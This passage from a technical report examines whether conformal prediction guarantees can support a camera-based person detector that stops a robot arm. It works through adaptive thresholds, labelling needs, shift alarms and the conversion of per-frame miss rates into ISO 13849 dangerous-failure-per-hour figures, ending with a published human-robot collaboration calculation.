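The same step size also produces an extreme reaction to a single miss. If the detector misses someone when the working limit α(t) is 0.001, the limit drops to about −0.004. It then rises by only 0.000005 per frame, so it stays negative for the next 799 frames. While the limit is negative, the theorem requires the method to return every possible answer, which for the robot means an alarm on every frame. At one labelled frame per passage, the arm would stand still for about twenty working days. If the controller used the detector's lowest threshold instead, it would still miss people without a candidate box, and the theorem would no longer apply.

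*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar drawback in a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained classifiers on company records from before February 2020 to predict details of orders, such as payment terms. The calibration data came from February to July 2020 and the test data from later. With a target of 90%, coverage dropped by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points across eight tasks. Adaptive conformal inference restored 48, 60 and 72 points on the three worst tasks. On one of these, it did so by listing between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible classes, which in the robot cell would be equivalent to an arm that hardly moves. Lee considers only one of the three still usable.

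### Where the labels would come from

The update rule requires the plant to learn of every miss. In normal operation nothing records that a person was missed, so the controller would record err(t) = 0 and raise the working limit, making the detector less cautious. If nobody reports any misses, α(t) rises from 0.001 to 0.01 in 1,800 frames, or three minutes of people in view at ten frames a second. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts its prediction sets more quickly, but its guarantee still depends on knowing whether each set contained the true answer.

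Using the model's own predictions as labels does not solve this. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain why in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. A model predicts the class with the best score, so the calibration scores look better than they would with the true classes, and the resulting threshold excludes the true class too often. On slightly altered pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method covered the true class 42% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Keeping the old threshold would have given 75%. When they replaced the predictions with random classes wherever the model was uncertain, coverage rose to 93%, but with 15 classes per picture, compared with 6 when they calibrated on true labels. The problem is worse for a person detector, because its output contains no entry for a person it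 missed.

A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, could supply independent labels. The scanner measures distances with its own light, so low sun or a failed lamp may not affect it the way they affect the camera. The controller could count a miss when the scanner detects an object and the camera detects nobody. But trolleys and vehicles also cause such disagreements, and a single miss counted in error can trigger the 799 frames of alarm described above. Staff would have to check each disagreement, so the correction would arrive hours later.

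The scanner also has to detect the people the camera misses. It may find 99% of all people but only half of those the camera misses, because the same pallets hide the rest from both sensors. The update rule then holds the recorded miss rate near 0.1%, while the true rate settles near 0.2%. In general, the true rate is α divided by the share of the camera's misses that the scanner reveals. Measuring this share requires another source of labels, such as a person watching the video.

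If the scanner revealed nearly every miss at once, it would be simpler to let it stop the arm. The camera would then be used to prevent needless stops rather than to protect people. The reply therefore works best where the scanner can't be used to stop the arm, for example because the arm must keep working while vehicles pass through the cell. There the scanner can pick out a few suspicious clips for staff to label, and the plant can use them to recalibrate from time to time. This would save a lot of labelling, but it doesn't provide the immediate and complete record of errors that the theorem requires.

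### A good average with several misses in a row

Even with perfect labels, the bound limits only the average over a long period, so a low miss rate in an easy summer can offset a high one in a difficult autumn. After 19,800 frames without a miss, about 33 minutes of people in view, the working limit has risen from 0.001 to 0.1. The detector can then miss about 20 frames in a row before the limit reaches zero. At ten frames a second this takes two seconds, during which a worker walks 3.2 metres, twice the distance between the edge of the monitored zone and the hazard in the DGUV example. If staff don't supply the labels until the next day, the detector can keep missing people for the rest of the shift.

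*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that tight control of the average can make the error rate less steady. The paper considers rules that keep the long-run error rate within κT^(−β) of α for every sequence of data, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. Such a rule can still perform about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on independent data when β is at most 1/2, but not when β is larger.

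Chance alone makes the number of misses vary. A detector with a constant miss rate of 0.1% misses 200 people out of 200,000, give or take about 14. A rule that must keep the count closer to 200 has to adjust the threshold, including raising it when there have been too few misses. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, so its miss rate keeps fluctuating even if nothing in the hall changes. But a safety designer has no reason to require a minimum number of misses. In the analysis of Gui and colleagues, the looser of the upper and lower limits determines how severe this problem is, so removing the lower limit avoids it.

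Gibbs and Candès later derived a bound on errors over shorter periods, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their method doesn't require the size of the shift to be known in advance, and it adapts when that size changes. This probably makes long runs of errors less of a concern for forecasting, where the true outcomes keep arriving, but a plant would still have to find out when its detector had missed someone.

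### Tests and alarms that stop the machine

The plant could instead leave the threshold alone and stop the arm once the guarantee no longer applies. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests of exchangeability, which examine each new example as it arrives and can help locate when a change occurred. One way to build such a test is to bet against exchangeability.

1. Start with a capital of 1. For each new person, check whether their confidence is among the lowest tenth of all those recorded so far. Under exchangeability, the probability of this is 1/10.
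2. If it is, double the capital. If not, multiply it by 8/9. Under exchangeability, the expected capital stays the same.
3. Stop the arm when the capital reaches 1,000. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/1,000.

If dirt on the lens raises the share of people in the lowest tenth to 20%, the capital grows by about 4.5% per passage. A test that starts when the change occurs takes about 155 passages, or four working days, to stop the arm. A test that has already been running for months takes longer, because its capital shrank before the change. Restarting the test regularly shortens this delay but adds false stops.

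Such a test again depends on labels, because people whom the detector misses are absent from its output. If dirt pushes some people below the threshold, the confidence scores of the rest may look the same as before. With complete labels, the plant can bet on the misses directly. Suppose the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the test multiplies the capital by 10 after a miss and by 0.99/0.999 after a detection. The capital then takes about 490 passages to reach 1,000. By then the detector has missed about five people, so the alarm comes too late to prevent several accidents or near-accidents.

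An out-of-distribution alarm can react to a single image. It compares features of the image, such as its brightness or the detector's internal signals, with those of the calibration images, and stops the arm if they differ too much. In the earlier example, a cell spends 1% of its time in a condition where the detector misses half of the people. An alarm that stops the arm in 90% of the frames from this condition lowers the overall miss rate from about 0.6% to 0.15%. The 0.15% depends on the 90%, which the plant cannot measure for a condition it has never recorded, although it can measure how often the alarm stops the arm under familiar conditions. The new product line would also fail to trigger the alarm if crouching people already appear in the calibration images and only become more common.

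A reliable signal that the images have changed does not show whether the miss rate has risen. Lee applied three general tests for distribution shift to the eight tasks in the COVID-19 study. One measures the distance between two samples, one trains a classifier to tell them apart, and one is an index that banks use to monitor credit scores. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, although coverage fell by only 0.1 points on one task and by 77.1 on another. The correlation between the strength of the signal and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

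The tests' sensitivity may partly explain this result. Lee counted any value above 0.002 on the credit index as a shift, although the customary threshold is 0.1, and each task had more than 70,000 validation records, enough to reveal very small differences. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alarms, but the low correlation suggests that it would not have identified the severely damaging shifts, although eight tasks are limited evidence.

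Lee found a better predictor of coverage loss: the share of a model's decisions that depends on its single most important input. Across 16 tasks, this share had a correlation of 0.85 with that loss. The predictor worked for one family of decision-tree models but much less well for neural networks, which include most camera-based detectors. In the robot cell, a general shift alarm can justify stopping work and collecting a new labelled sample. But if it goes off for every new lamp or change of jackets, staff will soon be tempted to turn it off.

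### What each remedy requires and promises

| Remedy | What the plant must know | Resulting promise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each condition | Labelled people from every condition, and the current condition at run time | Expected miss rate within α in each listed condition |
| One common threshold | Labelled people from every condition | Miss rate within α for any mix of the listed conditions, with more false alarms |
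| Weights from likelihood ratios | The exact change in the mix, and calibration examples of everything that will occur | Expected miss rate within α under the new mix |
| Fixed weights that favour recent images | Recent labelled people, and that conditions change slowly | Expected miss rate within α plus an amount nobody can calculate |
| Worst-case margin | An upper limit on the size of the shift | Expected miss rate within α for every shift up to that size, if any threshold qualifies |
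| Online adjustment | Whether the detector missed the person in each frame, including people it never marked | Average miss rate close to α in the long run, with runs of misses possible |
| Shift tests and out-of-distribution alarms | What familiar images look like; labels as well, if the test is to follow the miss rate | A limited rate of false stops while conditions stay the same, but no limit on misses after a change |

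## From misses per frame to dangerous failures per hour

A detector could stay within its miss-rate limit all year and still fail to meet a target for dangerous failures per hour. To convert misses per frame into dangerous failures per hour, the designer also has to know how often people enter the cell and how strongly misses cluster in time, neither of which is covered by a guarantee on misses per frame.

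### What PFH_D counts

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), follows IEC 62061 in defining the *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* (PFH_D) as how often, on average over a given period, a control system dangerously fails to perform a specified safety function. ISO 13849-1 uses the figure in the same way. For a conventional stop function, designers calculate it from component data. DGUV's *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849* describes a calculating disc that gives both PFH_D and the performance level from only a few parameters. ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report of March 2026, uses Markov models of how a system moves between working and failed states, and leaves out software requirements. Neither method is meant to measure how well a sensor recognises people.

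IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, classifies safety functions by how often they have to act. According to Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)*, a function is in low-demand mode if it has to act at most once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. Anything more frequent is high-demand or continuous mode. With ten entries an hour and 4,000 operating hours a year, the robot cell's stop function has to act about 40,000 times a year, so it is in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function itself keeps the machine safe at every moment. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples. A function that constantly adjusted the arm's speed to the distance of the nearest worker would be similar.

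The mode of operation determines which measure of failure designers use. In low-demand mode, a failure can stay hidden for months and does no harm until the function has to act, so they use the probability of failure on demand. They multiply it by the number of demands per hour to get the rate of hazardous events. In the other modes, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, PFH is itself the hazard rate. Equating the two makes sense for a relay that welds shut and stays shut. In the robot cell, the next worker arrives about six minutes later on average, so almost every such failure soon endangers somebody.

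A miss is different because it may last a fraction of a second and can occur only while somebody is in view. A probability per entry therefore seems the more natural measure, even though the cell is in high-demand mode. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand also ask whether it is reasonable for IEC 61508 to use one measure for both high-demand and continuous operation. According to a note from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure in high-demand mode.

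### Whether a miss belongs in the figure

A detector that overlooks a crouching worker hasn't broken, and experts disagree about whether such a miss counts towards PFH_D or is a systematic failure. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate. The definition also appears in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A miss fits this definition well because, given the same image, the detector will normally overlook the same worker again, and a new camera of the same type won't help.

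Designers normally leave systematic failures out of the calculation. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* describes PFH as a target for random hardware failures, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says that the standards treat all software faults as systematic. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the established solution is to prevent these faults with development methods that become more rigorous as the safety integrity level rises. Other industries are just as wary of failure rates for software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E as saying that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Even so, the paper uses the standards' failure rates as a rough guide to how reliable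 an AI system must be.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned model's errors should count toward the allowance for random failures. Conventional software behaves predictably, and careful development is supposed to make its errors negligible. A learned model is a statistical fit to data, so it will still make some errors however carefully it is developed. In their example, a SIL 1 function in low-demand mode may fail in at most 10% of demands. They allot 5% to the hardware and 5% to the model. Half of the model's share covers its estimated error rate, and the other half covers the chance that the estimate is wrong.

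TR 5469 is somewhere in between. It notes that many trained models are deterministic but that developers typically describe their performance statistically. It describes extending the assumptions used for random hardware failures to the operating environment as "relatively novel". Kurzidem and colleagues want developers to evaluate both systematic errors from unsuitable data or wrong assumptions and random errors from noise.

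Both sides are partly right. The detector's response to an image is systematic, but nobody controls which images arrive, so dangerous misses do occur at some rate per hour. If the calculation leaves them out, a cell whose hardware fails dangerously once in five million hours meets the numerical requirement for PL d even if the detector overlooks somebody every day. The designer would then have to show that the development process prevents such misses, and there is no agreed way to do this for a learned model. It seems best to state separate figures for the hardware and the misses, and to compare the second with the PFH_D limits as well, because a systematic failure can injure a worker as seriously as a random hardware failure.

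### What the standards require of learned components

The standards do little to settle what the numerical target should be. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Patel and Jung, 2026), ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for road vehicles, recommends deriving an AI system's requirements from its function, the safety requirements allocated to it, its range of inputs, its desired safety properties, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. A numerical target therefore has to come from the analysis of the whole vehicle or machine. Patel and Jung also report that if an AI system meets its requirements for only part of its inputs, developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system. They add that ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, uses the term "performance targets" without defining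 it.

IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people from machinery. Kurzidem and colleagues used it together with ISO 13849-1 to set their PL b limit, but still had to work out for themselves how to convert a miss rate per frame into a rate per hour. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a learned model at the outset, and recommend refining them during development.

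ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to set requirements for AI in safety functions, should eventually help, but it was still a draft in spring 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, on requirements, as a project that began in February 2025 and is to cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that supervise AI. The catalogue entry for Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the comment period for the committee draft, an early stage, closed on 11 April 2026. A separate report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, became a project only in June 2026.

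TR 5469 is available but sets no targets. It sorts AI components into three classes by how far existing safety standards can cover them, and places deep learning models in the second or third. For the second class, developers can add methods to close the gap. For the third, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. It does allow statistical evidence, in the form of a confidence interval for the largest error rate, provided that the test data are similar enough to the data in operation. Conformal guarantees depend on the same condition.

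### The conversion, factor by factor

For the robot cell, the calculation has four factors:

dangerous misses per hour = F × s × r × c.

F is the number of frames per hour, and s is the share of them that show a person. The factor r is the probability that a dangerous run of misses begins at a given frame that shows a person, and c is the probability that such a run leads to contact with the arm.

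At 25 frames a second, F is 90,000 frames an hour. If a person is present for 2.3 minutes of every hour, 3,450 of those frames show them. Ten entries an hour would then last an average of 13.8 seconds each.

The length of a dangerous run depends on the layout. Each missed frame delays the stop by 0.04 seconds, in which time a worker walks 6.4 centimetres. In this example, the designer has moved the edge of the monitored zone 32 centimetres further out than the ordinary calculation requires. Five misses in a row use up this margin, so every run of five or more counts as dangerous. The example starts with c equal to 1.

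Now suppose the detector misses the person in 1% of these frames, which is p = 0.01, or 34.5 misses an hour. If the misses are independent, a dangerous run begins when the detector finds the person in one frame and misses them in the next five:

r = (1 − p) × p⁵ ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹.

Multiplied by 3,450, this gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous runs per hour, which is within the limit for PL d.

If the detector has just missed someone, however, it will probably miss them again 0.04 seconds later, because the image has hardly changed. Call the probability of this q and suppose that it is 0.9, while the overall miss rate is still 1%. A run of misses ends after any given missed frame with probability 1 − q, so the share of frames at which a run ends is p(1 − q). As many runs begin as end, and a run that has begun reaches five frames with probability q⁴. This gives

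r = p × (1 − q) × q⁴ = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.6561 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 2.3 dangerous runs per hour, nearly seven million times as many as before.

The same conformal guarantee applies to both detectors. If the plant calibrates on one random frame from each passage, as it should, each detector misses the person in 1% of the calibration frames, and the plant cannot tell from these frames which detector is dangerous. The next table varies q while keeping the miss rate at 1%. All rows but the last treat the 3,450 frames as one continuous sequence.

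| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Dangerous runs per hour | Average length of a run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 seconds |
| 2% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 seconds |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.04 seconds |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.4 seconds |
| 99% | 0.3 | 4 seconds |
| One passage in a hundred missed from entry to exit | 0.1 | 13.8 seconds |

Raising q, the chance that a miss is followed by another, from 1% to 2% takes the cell out of PL d. In the last two rows, dangerous runs are rarer but last long enough for a worker to walk to the arm. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, q would have to be under about 1.3%. The plant could test this on its own video, where about 230 separate misses, none followed by another, would show with 95% confidence that q is low enough, but a real detector would almost certainly fail this test.

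Without any assumption about how misses cluster, the miss rate per frame gives only a weak limit on dangerous runs. Each dangerous run contains at least five misses, so the 34.5 misses an hour can form at most 6.9 dangerous runs. To lower this limit to 10⁻⁶ an hour, the miss rate per frame would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Even an average guarantee of that rate would require about 690 million calibration frames.

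The nine-frame result of Kurzidem and colleagues also falls short of PL b when converted to failures per hour. At their miss rate and with 3,450 frames an hour, nine misses in a row would occur about once in 95 hours even if misses were independent, which is a thousand times too often. Under the same assumption, meeting PL b would require 15 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

The example assumes that the arm restarts as soon as the detector has missed the worker for five frames in a row. If it instead stays still until someone presses a reset button outside the cell, only misses in the first five frames of each entry matter. With q = 0.9, the detector misses all five in 0.01 × 0.9⁴ = 0.66% of entries, or 0.07 times an hour instead of 2.3. The real figure may be higher, because a person only half inside the image is probably harder to detect than the average person.

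### A similar calculation for cars

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of conversion for automated vehicles by multiplying the rate of serious perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. This probability is about 20% on German motorways, based on drone recordings of traffic. To have fewer than one serious collision in a million hours, a car could therefore make only about five serious errors in that time.

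Oboril and colleagues then tried the model on a LiDAR detector that finds around 90% of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three serious misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They count each frame separately and report 12.1 errors per second, although their figures give 12.1 per hour. The resulting time between collisions is 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses as three events would have given about 2.3 hours.

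They acknowledge that if a detector misses an object in 500 of 1,000 frames, their model gives the same error rate whether this was one long miss or a hundred short ones. They plan to include duration in later work. For the robot cell, the rows of the table differ in how long each miss lasts.

Their multiplication also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent, which is doubtful in a robot cell. A worker who leans under the arm to free a jammed part is in an unusual posture, partly hidden, and within reach. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average share of time spent near the arm would then underestimate the danger.

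### The chance of contact, and the risk of counting it twice

Not every dangerous run injures someone, because the arm may be at the other end of the cell or the worker may step back, so c could be well below 1. But PFH_D counts failures of the safety function, not injuries. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1, which Certifico reproduces, also allows for some of these circumstances when it sets the required performance level. If the designer has already justified a lower required performance level on the grounds that workers can step back, the same argument can't also reduce c.

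The calculation has to include the share of time with a person present, since the detector can't miss a person who isn't there. But if short exposure has also lowered the required level, the designer has counted it twice. In the example, ten entries an hour count as high exposure by ZVEI's criteria, so exposure has not lowered the required level.

Including a contact factor would not make the failure rate in this example acceptable. If only one dangerous run in a hundred led to contact, the clustered detector would still cause a collision about every 44 hours.

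### Calibrating on whole passages

The designer can avoid the assumptions about clustering by treating each passage as one calibration example. The loss for a passage is 1 if the detector misses the person in at least five consecutive frames, and 0 otherwise. With the ordering of boxes described earlier, lowering the threshold can turn a missed frame into a found one but never the reverse. It therefore cannot lengthen a run of misses or raise the loss, so the conformal rule applies unchanged.

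The guarantee requires whole passages to be exchangeable, but the frames within a passage can depend on each other in any way. If each passage is dangerous with an expected probability of at most α and ten people enter per hour, the expected number of dangerous passages per hour is at most 10α. This holds even if the passages are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

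Calibrating on passages would distinguish the two detectors in the example. With q = 0.9, about a fifth of passages contain a dangerous run, so a sample of 50 would include about ten, whereas with independent misses it would almost certainly include none. Because single missed frames no longer count, a detector whose misses are isolated might get a higher threshold than under calibration by frame, and so produce fewer false alarms.

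If any person box stops the arm, the labelling only requires staff to note when each worker enters and leaves. A program can then look for five consecutive frames without a box. As with the silent-frame loss, however, a box around a coat on a hook would hide a miss.

Strict targets are still hard to reach. If the designer counts every missed entry as dangerous and there are ten entries an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ per entry. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence requires about 30 million independent entries without a miss. The table shows what shorter recordings can establish if the detector misses no entry.

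| Recording at ten entries an hour | Passages | 95% upper bound per hour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 300 | 0.1 | one dangerous miss in ten hours |
| One year of 4,000 hours | 40,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 times the upper limit of PL a |
| 7.5 years | 300,000 | 10⁻⁴ | upper limit of PL a |
| 750 years | 30 million | 10⁻⁶ | upper limit of PL d |

A busier cell wouldn't reduce the number of hours needed. It would collect passages faster, but each passage would have to be correspondingly safer, so showing a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour always takes about three million hours without a failure. Braband and Schäbe give three million failure-free hours as the minimum for accepting an AI system at SIL 1 based on its operating record, and 300 million for SIL 4, and they note that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice. A manufacturer with a thousand identical cells could reach three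 million hours in nine months, if the cells were similar enough to count as one population. Somebody would still have to check 30 million passages for misses, which would take about 115,000 hours at normal playing speed.

The limit also applies to the whole chain, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* notes, so the detector can use only part of the limit. If the camera, the controller and the drives use half, the detector needs 60 million passages.

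Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, also consider whole journeys rather than single observations, and bound the probability that a mobile robot enters an unsafe area at any point. The main difficulty they identify is correlation, because an area that is hard to recognise now will probably be hard to recognise a moment later. They reserve a third of the permitted risk for surroundings in which recognition fails altogether, and for the rest they deliberately assume a lower detection rate than they measured. This gives a guarantee that 90% of journeys are safe, and in simulation the robot avoided the unsafe area in about 93% of the hazardous tasks. The approach is sound in principle, but the safety margin rests on judgement rather than measurement, and the guarantee allows one unsafe journey in ten, which is far more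 than one in ten million.

### What redundancy can contribute

Adding a second sensor seems to reduce the testing needed. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss at most one entry in about 3,160, and their misses are independent, both miss the same entry at most about once in ten million entries. The plant could then verify each sensor's rate with about 9,500 passages instead of 30 million.

The reduction in test passages comes entirely from assuming independence, and verifying that assumption takes as many passages as it eliminates. The plant would have to show that the scanner misses at most one in 3,160 of the people the camera has missed. That requires about 9,500 people missed by the camera. Since the camera misses one person per 3,160 passages, collecting them takes 30 million passages.

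A second sensor loses most of its benefit if even a few misses have a shared cause. Suppose that the camera and the scanner each miss one entry in a thousand. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same entry one time in a million, or 10⁻⁵ times per hour. But if 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the scanner miss, such as a stack of pallets that hides the worker from both, the joint rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Adding the scanner then reduces the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of at most 20, instead of the 1,000 that independence would give.

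The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and types of sensor. Designers who rely on redundancy are expected to use verification, validation and simulation to support the claim that there are no common causes of failure. By this standard, three cameras that share one detector are weak protection. They help when a box hides a worker from one side, but all three may fail to recognise someone in a fire protection suit.

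The motion detection that Kurzidem and colleagues add is more diverse because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. It should work well at the entrance, where people have to move. It is less useful for a worker who crouches to tie a shoe, who is nearly still as well as in an unusual posture. This is another reason to keep the arm stopped until someone resets it.

### Physical limits and conventional safeguards

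Mechanical measures can lower the target. If the arm is too weak and slow to cause irreversible injury, and workers are exposed frequently but have a real chance of avoiding harm, the level required by the risk graph drops from PL d to PL b. PL b allows ten times as many dangerous failures, so three million passages without a failure would be enough. A mechanical stop can also keep the arm out of most of the cell. If only one worker in twenty then comes within its reach, the detector can miss twenty times as many entries for the same number of dangerous misses. However, the plant then needs evidence about the workers who do come within reach, and they may be the hardest to see.

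The most effective measure is probably to take the decision away from the detector. Braband and Schäbe suggest having a simple conventional system with the necessary safety integrity level check every dangerous decision and block it if necessary. In the robot cell, a light barrier could stop the arm whenever anything enters, unless the detector positively identifies a vehicle. If the detector returned no boxes, the arm would stop. The dangerous errors would then be mistaking a person for a vehicle and overlooking someone walking close beside a vehicle. These errors should be rarer than misses in general, and the plant could calibrate against them in the same way, with one loss per entry. The designer would still have to show that they occur in fewer than one entry in ten million, but only for the entries in which the detector allows the arm to keep moving.

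## A published calculation for a robot working beside a person

By the reasoning above, a plant needs about three million hours without a dangerous miss to show that its detector meets PL d. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, reports a PFH_D just below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. The team used a very large simulation and less than an hour of one person's recorded movements. Their system uses conformal prediction, but the hourly figure comes from binomial bounds on test data.

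### From two camera images to a stopped robot

Instead of drawing boxes, the system estimates where 13 of a person's joints are and where they will be over the next 0.4 seconds.

1. Two cameras film the person at 25 frames a second. An adapted version of the detector YOLO26 finds each joint in both images and estimates how uncertain its position is.
2. Triangulation turns the two views into a three-dimensional position for each joint, again with an uncertainty.
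3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, and predicts the next ten.
4. The program puts a sphere around each predicted joint position, 130 spheres in all. Each should contain the true position with 99.99% probability.
5. A safety program called SARA shield extends the spheres to the whole body and lets the robot move only if its path avoids them.

Conformal prediction sets the size of the spheres in step 4. For each joint and each of the ten moments, the team divided the errors on the calibration data by the largest standard deviation the network had predicted. A sphere's radius is the network's current standard deviation times a fixed factor, the 99.99th percentile of these ratios. The factor is larger if the network tends to be overconfident.

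*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the shield. Every 4 milliseconds, in each control cycle, the shield plans one short step of the intended movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then checks the whole sequence against every place the person's body could reach before the robot has stopped. If nothing overlaps, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. This means that a robot that starts at rest always has a checked way to stop.

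This argument assumes that the error and delay in the measured pose are limited, that people move no faster than a fixed speed, and that the robot follows its planned path within a known tolerance. In the original experiments, a motion-tracking system measured the pose. The newer system instead uses cameras and learned models, whose errors have no fixed limit, so the spheres contain the joints only with a certain probability.

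### What happens when an image looks unfamiliar

The system has two out-of-distribution alarms, one for the camera image and one for the sequence of poses. Both use the score from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024), which summarises how strongly a trained network's outputs depend on its parameters and can detect inputs unlike the training data. The team set each threshold so that about 10% of the calibration inputs score above it.

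If the image alarm goes off, the program discards the new pose and uses the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new prediction of the person's movement only if the last three poses came from accepted images and the second alarm is silent. Otherwise it keeps using the old prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

Without this reuse, a single rejected image would make the next 50 predictions unusable. The team calculates that 92.3% of predictions would fail if the alarm rejected 5% of images, a figure that assumes the rejections are independent. In the test, the alarm was set to reject about 10% of images, but requiring 50 accepted images in a row made only 16.6% of the pose histories unusable, so the rejections must have been heavily clustered. Requiring only three reduced the share to 12.6% and raised the average position error from 54.1 to 55.2 millimetres. The team acknowledges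 that the conformal calibration does not cover reused predictions.

The alarms recognise very unusual inputs well. The first separated images of people from images of tigers with an AUROC of 0.998, and the second separated real movements from shuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.986. But in the test behind the hourly figure, filtering out unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions, whereas discarding a tenth of the predictions at random would have removed about 44. Most failures apparently occurred when an ordinary-looking person moved in a way the network did not predict.

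### The argument for the hourly figure

1. A prediction failure, F, means that at least one joint lies outside its sphere at one of the predicted moments. A dangerous failure, D, means that the robot touches the person although the shield had judged the movement safe.
2. D cannot happen without F. If every sphere contains its joint, the person is inside the region that the shield checked, and the robot stays out of that region. Therefore P(D) = P(F) × P(D given F).
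3. The shield checks the path every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour, so PFH_D = 900,000 × P(F) × P(D given F).
4. To estimate P(F), the team counted failures in the test recordings and calculated an upper binomial bound.
5. To estimate P(D given F), they replayed the failed predictions in a simulation, with the person at random positions around a robot that was moving objects from place to place. They counted the contacts and calculated a second binomial bound.
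6. They multiplied the two bounds. For a combined confidence of 99.999%, each bound needs a confidence of 99.9995%.

The multiplication in step 3 is valid even if failures cluster, because it counts every dangerous check separately. One accident may involve many dangerous checks in a row, so the formula tends to overstate the number of accidents.

Clustering does matter in step 4, because a binomial bound requires independent observations. Each observation is a window of 50 poses, and consecutive windows share 49 of them. The team therefore replaced the number of windows N with an effective sample size,

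N_eff = N / (2L), where L = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …).

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring windows, ρ₂ the correlation two windows apart, and so on. The additional 2 is there because the team split each 50-frame-per-second recording into two interleaved sequences that show almost the same movement.

The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the recordings, which average about 25 minutes per person. That would give 75,000 windows, and 436 failures would be 0.58% of them. If all the windows were independent, the upper bound on P(F) would be about 0.7%. With L = 9, the effective sample is about 4,200 windows with 24 failures, and the bound rises to 1.3%, the figure the team reports.

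The simulation produced 4 contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements. This is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, with an upper bound of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The result is

900,000 × 1.3 × 10⁻² × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A fifth contact would have raised this to 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, above the limit for PL d. The team could then have lowered the second bound by running more placements, which only takes computing time. Lowering the first bound requires more recordings of people.

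### What the conformal step contributes

The team repeated the calculation with other ways of sizing the spheres.

| Method | Misses per joint position | Median volume | Upper bound on P(F) | Contacts | PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed walking speed from ISO 13855 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Largest conformal factor for all joints | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.413 m³ | 0.046% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
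| Separate conformal factors, all inputs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Separate conformal factors, unfamiliar inputs removed | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No conformal calibration | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

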